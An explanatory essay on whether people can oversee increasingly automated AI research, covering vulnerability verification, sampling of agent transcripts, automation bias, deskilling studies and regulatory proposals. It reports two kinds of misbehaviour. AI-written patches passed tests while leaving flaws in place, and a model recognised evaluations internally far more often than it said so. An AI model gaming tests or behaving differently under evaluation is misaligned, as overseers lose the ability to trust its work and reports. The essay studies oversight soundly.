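Critics of Glasswing have focused on how few flaws have been fixed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of individual findings, whose details it reveals over time. VulnCheck, a security company, analysed the ledger's 7,349 entries and found only 217 marked as fixed, which it calls a "staggering failure". Poireault reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Most of the rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

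The number of fixes is a poor measure of how well people can verify AI's work. A reviewer verifies a flaw by showing that it is real, but fixing it requires a maintainer to change the code without breaking anything else and then release a new version. A maintainer may agree that a flaw is real and still not fix it, perhaps because attackers can't reach that part of the program or because the maintainer is a volunteer who has no time.

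The ledger's count is also low. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws by the same date. Delays in updating the ledger may explain part of the difference. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. But even 629 is only about 12% of the flaws reported to maintainers. The security firms had confirmed nearly ten times as many flaws as maintainers had fixed, so in this case people were verifying AI's findings much faster than they were acting on them.

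Delays in checking can also waste reviewers' time. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and suggests that other people find flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. A flaw that two people have found is still real, so the duplicates don't cast doubt on the 94% success rate, although VulnCheck thinks they do. But reviewers who confirm flaws that someone else has already reported have less time for new ones.

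Maintainers could also ask AI to write the fixes, but then someone has to verify them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two AI models six serious flaws to fix. They counted a fix as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few fixes met this standard. The models often blocked only some attacks, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place.

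Newer models have since replaced ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the success rate has probably changed. The experiment still illustrates well the leak that Catalini and colleagues describe. A maintainer who saw only that the tests had passed would think the program was safe and might stop looking for the flaw.

### Reading the work of ten thousand researchers

Automated research could produce far more for people to check than Glasswing has. Lermen imagines 10,000 AI agents that each write 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or almost a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through an average of about 86 million words a day. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing power has been growing, by a factor of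 about 3.3 a year, the ratio would reach a million within about four years.

The estimate is rough, and in some ways too high. Agents spend time waiting for experiments to finish, and writing 1,000 tokens a second requires very fast hardware. The head of a laboratory also doesn't read every note a colleague makes. But even if the agents wrote at a tenth of the speed and only a tenth of their text mattered, they would still produce 100 times as much important text as a thousand full-time readers could read.

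People would have to rely on extremely short summaries. At 10,000 to 1, a summary of a 90,000-word book would be nine words long, and an AI would have to decide which nine words people needed to see. Lermen points out that the summaries would be useful only if people could trust the AI that wrote them, and researchers are still working out how to make AI trustworthy. He also expects people to check less carefully after a long run of good results.

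Random checks avoid some of this. If people check *n* outputs at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/*n* of all outputs are faulty. Three hundred clean results would mean, with the same confidence, a fault rate below 1%. The calculation is the same for ten thousand outputs and for ten billion, so human checking doesn't have to grow with AI's output if people only want to know how common mistakes are. This works even when AI has chosen everything else people read, because a random draw doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

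Checking real work also helps, because an AI may recognise special tests. Lermen cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which researchers examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. An AI can't easily prepare for a check of its ordinary work if people choose the sample after the work is done.

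Sampling is much less useful for catching rare disasters. To be equally confident that fewer than one output in a million was dangerous, people would have to check three million outputs and find no dangerous ones. They would also need to be able to recognise a dangerous output, which might take months for a battery design and years for a decision about which chemistry to develop. People would therefore need to know where to look, which takes the kind of experience that Catalini and colleagues expect automation to erode.

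In August, people at Anthropic were reading about 50 flagged transcripts a week. Suppose they also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week and found no problems for a year. They could then be fairly sure that fewer than about one in 870 unflagged transcripts contained a problem. If the agents produced a million unflagged transcripts a week, more than a thousand of them could still contain problems.

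## Whether people stay fit to oversee work they no longer do

Reading a sample of AI's work is useful only if the readers can tell a dangerous result from a sound one. Until now, people have mostly learned to do this by doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people responsible for work they no longer practice. She was writing about industrial plants and cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control while people watched them and stepped in when something went wrong.

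### What happens to people who watch machines

An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new setting smoothly, with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching a computer do the job, the experienced operator may be no better than the novice. The operator is also most likely to have to step in when something unusual has happened, and that takes more skill than usual.

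Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that much time.

Watching is hard in itself. Experiments in the 1940s showed that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. To keep operators alert, managers sometimes made them write down the readings, but people can copy a number without taking it in.

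The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge warned that the new systems depended on these people's skills, which later operators could not be expected to have. Catalini and colleagues express much the same worry in their equation for human experience.

Suppose an engineer at the battery company approves 400 software changes a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about every 25 working days. If the AI improves until only one in a million is dangerous, she will see one about every ten years. She will then get almost no practice at recognising dangerous changes and have little reason to expect one on any given day.

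Her customers could still be safer. If she used to catch 80% of the dangerous changes and now catches only 20%, the share of all changes that are dangerous and get past her has still fallen from one in 50,000 to one in 1.25 million. The loss of her skill matters more if the AI suddenly becomes less reliable, for example because the company switches to a new kind of battery, or if the company asks for the wrong thing and the AI does exactly that.

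### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by having students do a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that usually told them when something needed their attention. They noticed only 59% of the events it missed, although their gauges showed everything they needed. Students without the computer noticed 97%.

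Professionals make the same kind of mistake. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to risk categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

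Experience therefore made little difference except when the machine was wrong. This suggests that automation bias and loss of skill could reinforce each other. People who have done less of the work themselves may find it harder to notice a bad suggestion, and accepting more of the machine's suggestions gives them less practice at judging for themselves.

### Human approval as a safeguard

Many governments let officials use algorithms, such as those that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided a person makes or reviews the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but experiments suggest people mostly can't. People often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice, and some override it in ways that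 disadvantage Black defendants.

Green also objects that these policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can point to the official who reviews each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green also says reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025). His review of the evidence is a good reason not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight must fail when reviewers have more time and better training.

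The largest comparison of people and AI working together and alone is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

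People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, presumably because the people knew when to ignore the AI. As AI gets better, fewer tasks will be like this one. Later work with a more capable model fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

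These experiments measure average accuracy, but oversight is often meant to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten good battery designs lowers the average, but may be worth employing if she also stops one that would have caught fire. The experiments can't show how often that happens.

AI agents make reviewing harder because they do so much between one human decision and the next. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the people who oversee agents suffer from "approval fatigue". An agent asks for permission so often, and nearly always for something harmless, that the user stops reading the requests. They also cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

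They also describe how tired reviewers could make the AI worse without anyone intending it. Companies often train AI systems on users' reactions. If users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour confident, skimmable summaries, and users will then have even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper reports no new experiment, and much of the evidence it cites is about people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who supervise AI. The slogan also covers two separate problems, fatigue after a morning of approving requests, which a break may fix, and loss of skill after five years without writing code, which takes practice to reverse.

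Asking people to approve fewer actions could reduce fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve everything an agent does. It recommends that people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is, and approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. That would save their attention for the decisions that need it. But people would face Bainbridge's problem again after a long run in which they hardly ever saw a mistake.

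Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards that the pictures were inserted. The screeners get regular practice and have no reason to think the scanner is faulty.

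### Doctors who got used to AI help

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after.

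In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If using AI caused the difference, it reduced these experts' detection rate by about a fifth within a few months.

The fall could have several other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from an unusually high 37.5% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall fall. That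 drop may be due to chance, since unusually high rates tend to come down anyway.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also puzzling because they had found more without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors whom AI use had already made worse at working alone. But a change in the patients could also have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

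Newer studies haven't found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
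|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from before the doctors had the AI to after they no longer had it. The less experienced doctors detected more while they had the AI, but didn't clearly keep the gain.

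This doesn't refute the Polish result. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided performance while the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the doctors no longer had AI. Doctors might look less carefully while they expect help and recover once it stops. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. And since the AI didn't help these doctors find more, they may never have relied on it much.

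In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their performance on examinations done without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at one hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So it is plausible that AI makes experts lose their skills, but the evidence is weak.

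### Programmers who were still learning

The evidence is better that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write two small features with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

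The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need most to oversee an AI programmer. The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, access to AI almost certainly caused the lower scores.

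Anthropic also watched recordings of the programmers and sorted 24 of those with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
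| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the people without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts also finished slightly sooner than the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall difference, because the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

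The quiz came right after the task, so the study can't show whether the gap would last. A programmer who used Trio every day for a year might catch up, or might keep asking the AI. The study also didn't test whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

Later studies have found broadly similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI, but that their unaided performance afterward is unchanged or worse, depending on how the AI was designed to help. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale.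 Companies' records of how people use AI can't settle that question, because they don't show what people could do without it.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

People can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and sorted occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The number in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

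Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or growing in those where they use it to assist their own work.

This gap is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures don't establish the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

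Interest rates are one rival explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then followed interest rates. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to start in exposed jobs. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The study's records of graduates' first jobs end in 2024. Higher interest rates may have started a decline that AI then continued.

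Young workers in these occupations have also had bad years before. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government data to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. On this measure, young workers in exposed industries lost about 16% relative to the others in the recent period, compared with about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. AI can't have caused the earlier losses, but older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they seem to have kept them.

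Studies comparing employers that use AI with other employers have found different results. Meng and Chen cite one study in which American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors, and another in which firms that adopted an AI coding tool hired more junior software engineers. In Denmark, the decline among young workers wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

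Whatever the cause, employers who hire a fifth fewer beginners today will have roughly a fifth fewer people with twenty years' experience in the 2040s. That would still leave plenty of experts to check AI's work. The shortage would become serious if beginner hiring kept falling, or if the beginners who did get jobs learned as little as the programmers who had AI write all their code.

### How chess players and pilots keep their skills

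Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone, and have learned from them. Chess computers reached Western players before players in the Soviet bloc. *Training with AI* (Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, 2023) used this difference and found that players with access to the computers improved more. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. The quality of the moves changed little from 1950 until a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and then it rose clearly. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves also seemed to pick up ideas new to them.

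A chess player who let a computer choose every move would presumably learn as little as the programmers in the first row of Anthropic's table. But tournaments ban computers, so players have to find good moves alone. They usually think about a position before they look at the computer's answer, and the next game shows whether they have learned anything.

Airline pilots are more like someone overseeing AI, because the autopilot does most of the flying. They return to a simulator every six to twelve months to practise emergencies, and can lose their jobs if they do badly. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but many had more trouble keeping track of where they were or working out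 which instrument had failed. How well they did these tasks seemed to depend on how closely they followed the flight when the automation was on.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows the danger of a gap in simulator training. Ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew didn't recognise what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Airlines could have included this in the simulator, and regulators later required more such training.

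Bainbridge proposed preparing operators for unforeseen faults by using simulators to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses to known problems, and by having operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift if possible. Such hands-on practice would be harder to arrange in an automated laboratory. A pilot can easily land by hand once a week, but a person who took over an AI's research for an afternoon might not get far enough to learn anything.

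### When AI helps people learn

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. Others used a version that gave hints based on teachers' notes and was designed not to give away the answer. Both groups did much better than usual while they had the AI. In an exam without it, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Those who had used the version with hints did about as well as students who had never had AI.

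So it matters whether people still have to work out the answer. The programmers who learned most from AI asked it for explanations, and chess players try to find the move themselves. But in Turkey, hints prevented the harm without producing a lasting gain over learning without AI.

People also seem to benefit from knowing they will have to perform without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except those who also took part in major contests that forbid AI. The contests may have given them a reason to practise properly, but the study favours the explanation that only people who practise properly qualify.

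An engineer who oversees an automated battery plant would have neither of these advantages unless someone arranged them. Her work wouldn't require her to solve a problem before seeing the AI's solution, and she might never have to work without the AI. Her employer could make her solve some problems alone and test her every six months, as airlines do with pilots. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in. A company would find that spending hard to justify for the same reason.

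## Proposals for keeping human decisions in technology development

Most proposals for keeping people involved rely on laws, agreements between rivals, or technology that makes people more useful. This is because a company that struggles to justify testing its engineers every six months will probably not keep people involved out of goodwill. Some proposals would stop AI from doing all of the research, while others are meant to preserve people's understanding or bargaining power once it does.

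### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk it poses, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps run the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely. The article requires human approval only for AI that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. Two trained people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

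Article 14 mostly puts people on the loop, where they can watch and step in. It covers their understanding and their power to refuse, but it doesn't mention time. A system could meet its design rules even if the overseer had only 72 seconds for each decision. The article also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on developers neglects the design of the system and the conditions in which people use it. A warning about automation bias doesn't give an engineer more time to get through 400 changes in a day.

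These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay gives the EU more time but does not fix rules that demand too much of companies.

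Even when it applies, Article 14 will do little to keep people in research. It would preserve some human power over decisions that AI makes about people, but the Act's text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI that companies develop and use solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* adds that research and prototyping before a system's release are exempt. An AI that designed sodium cells in a laboratory could therefore work without any human overseer.

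Togelius suggests a stricter law that would require a person to make the decisions in certain roles and answer for the results. Overseers would need a licence to show that they understood the process, and testers would regularly try to get mistakes past them. Security firms already test computer systems this way by attacking them with the owner's permission. At the battery company, testers might slip one dangerous software change a week into the engineer's queue. After a year, they could easily tell an engineer who catches 80% of such changes from one who catches 20%.

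This would make people necessary by law and give some of them a reason to keep learning how the technology works. It would also partly answer Ben Green's objection that a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because the tests would show whether the reviewer was effective. It would slow the work and add the salaries of overseers who spend part of their time training. Togelius sketches the idea in a blog post and hasn't said which roles it would cover.

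*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports a warning by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 30 November that AI development might soon involve few people or none. To keep humans in control, he wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check the developers' work. Governments would also try to direct AI towards science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

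A fully automated laboratory could satisfy all of this as long as people could stop it, because the compact would protect their ability to intervene without requiring that they take part in the work. Even intervention may be hard to guarantee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and nobody can say what the compact would cost until it does.

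### What a human step costs

Suppose people keep a share *h* of the time that a research project used to take, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

The table shows what this means for a project that used to take 1,000 days, if AI works 100 times faster than people.

| Share people keep | Days people need | Days AI needs | Total days | Overall gain |
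|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9 times |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 59.5 | 17 times |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 50 times |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 times |

If people still do a tenth of the old work, the project takes 109 days instead of 1,000. Full automation would cut that to 10 days, so a patient waiting for a drug gets nine tenths of the possible time saving even with the human step. But a company that keeps the step would take about eleven times as long as a rival that drops it. The delay can therefore look ruinous to a company comparing itself with its rivals, even if it looks small to the public, which compares it with how long projects used to take.

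The temptation to drop the step also grows as AI improves. A company that drops it becomes faster by a further factor of

1 − *h* + *hs*.

If people keep the tasks that took 1% of development time before AI, and AI does the rest 10 times faster than people did, development takes only 1.09 times as long as it would if AI did everything. It takes about twice as long when AI works 100 times faster, and about 11 times as long when AI works 1,000 times faster. A human role that hardly anyone notices now could become the main delay even if it takes no longer than before.

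Whether money can reduce the delay depends on what people are doing. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and asks how much faster AI could make it. Research suffers from bottlenecks in his model, because a task that goes badly holds up the rest. In his main example, people start with half the tasks and two thirds of the budget. If AI then becomes infinitely productive at everything it does, progress speeds up by a factor of

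(⅔ × *ρ*)^−2,

where *ρ* is the share of their present tasks that people keep. If they keep 75%, research goes only 4 times faster, however brilliant the AI. If they keep 10%, it goes 225 times faster.

The 225-fold speedup is far more than the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law would give if the tasks that still need people took a tenth of the time, because Jones assumes the team can move its money between tasks. Progress is 15 times faster because the other tasks no longer take any effort, and 15 times faster again because the team can spend its whole budget on the few that still need people. This works for a pile of designs that many reviewers can read at once, but not for a single decision, since hiring a second director won't help the first decide any sooner. It also requires enough qualified people to hire, and they could be scarce if companies had stopped training them.

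Research has bottlenecks other than people. Jones notes that his computer can invert a large table of regression data in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Laboratories also need microscopes, buildings and materials. In Jones's model, if people keep all their present tasks and AI becomes infinitely good at half the work machines now do, the gain is only 44%. He cites estimates for hundreds of fields suggesting that bottlenecks of about this strength are typical.

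Some delays would remain even if no people were involved. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they must find, build and test each improvement before they can work out the next. AI researchers would face the same constraint. They would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, which is harder when they all think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

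Human decisions may therefore delay research very little where experiments are slow. Suppose AI designs a battery cell in 2 days, the laboratory tests it for 60 days and an engineer takes 5 days to decide what to do next. Removing the engineer would shorten the cycle from 67 days to 62, making research 8% faster. If she could decide while the next cells were being tested, removing her might save no time. But if the test took one day, as it might for software, removing her would cut the cycle from 8 days to 3. Trammell also expects AI teams to get better at dividing up work and thinks AI could become more varied than any human team. As AI improved in these ways, the engineer's five days would matter more.

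By Jones's figures, productivity grew by about 1.8% a year as people went from horse-drawn carts to smartphones. If AI raised that to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times. Even if keeping a substantial human role in research slowed progress, societies could still get richer faster than they ever have, though that wouldn't help anyone who needed a particular cure next year.

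### Waiting before the next model

Some people inside the AI industry want to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation in November. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

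AI would still do most of the research under this plan. The wait is meant to give people time to understand each model before the next one arrives. A company that takes 120 days to develop each model can complete 3.0 cycles a year, and a 75-day wait would reduce that to 1.9. If AI shortened development to 30 days, the same wait would cut the number of cycles from 12.2 to 3.5. However fast the AI became, the company could complete at most 4.9 cycles a year with a 75-day wait.

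Waiting would reduce progress less than it reduced the number of cycles, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. They could also sell the new model, if it was safe enough, and watch how it behaved.

People need understanding and the power to refuse, as well as time. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks (77 days), so a similar study would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Finding a serious problem on day 77 would matter only if someone could then extend the wait. Amodei's proposal that governments be able to block training is therefore at least as important as the length of the wait.

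David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competition. That suspicion is reasonable for any proposal from a market leader, but it fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Risk assessments and outside tests cost a small company about as much as a large one, so requiring them would favour large companies. The wait, however, would restrict whoever had the strongest model most, and competitors could use the time to catch up. A law could exempt small developers from the assessments and tests while applying the wait to any model above a certain capability. No country has yet adopted such a wait.

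### Why rivals would drop the human step

A company may think it wise to keep a decision in human hands and still automate it because a rival might. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push AI companies to automate research as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the consequences. People would then have less time to review the work, and less of it would be in a form they could understand.

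Catalini and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In their model of rivalry between countries, each side's security is

own capability − *ψ* × rival's capability,

where *ψ* measures how much the rival's strength matters. The same reasoning applies to two AI companies. Suppose each works at 50 times the old speed with a small human step and at 100 times without it, and *ψ* is 1. Suppose also that each company that drops the step creates dangers that cost both of them 10. The table shows how the first company fares.

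| | Rival keeps the step | Rival drops the step |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the step | 0 | −60 |
| Company drops the step | 40 | −20 |

The company gains 40 by dropping the human step, whether or not its rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both drop the step and end up at −20, although they could have stayed at 0 by keeping it. An agreement to keep it would hold if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeded 40. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to exceed 80. It would also have to rise over time, since faster AI increases the gain from dropping the human step.

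The figures are invented, and the model leaves out reasons real companies have to cooperate. They deal with each other repeatedly, and a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation for all. But these reasons can support cooperation only if each company can find out what the others are doing. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues noted that outsiders still depended almost entirely on what companies chose to publish about automation, and that new transparency laws didn't focus on automation.

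An agreed wait on large training runs would be much easier to verify than some other rules, because a company would struggle to hide the thousands of chips and the electricity that each run needs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips to see whether their owner had broken an agreed limit. Governments would need to know who owned the chips, and inspection would become harder if better methods let people train dangerous models with far fewer of them.

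Verifying that a person really made a decision is harder. Catalini and colleagues propose "cryptographic receipts", tamper-proof records of which model ran, what it did and who approved it. They want democracies to admit foreign AI services to their markets only if the providers can supply such evidence, so that companies would have to meet safety standards to sell there. But a receipt can show only that the engineer pressed the button, which she might have done after two seconds. Togelius's planted mistakes would be better evidence that she was thinking. Market access would also have little influence on a country building AI for its own armed forces.

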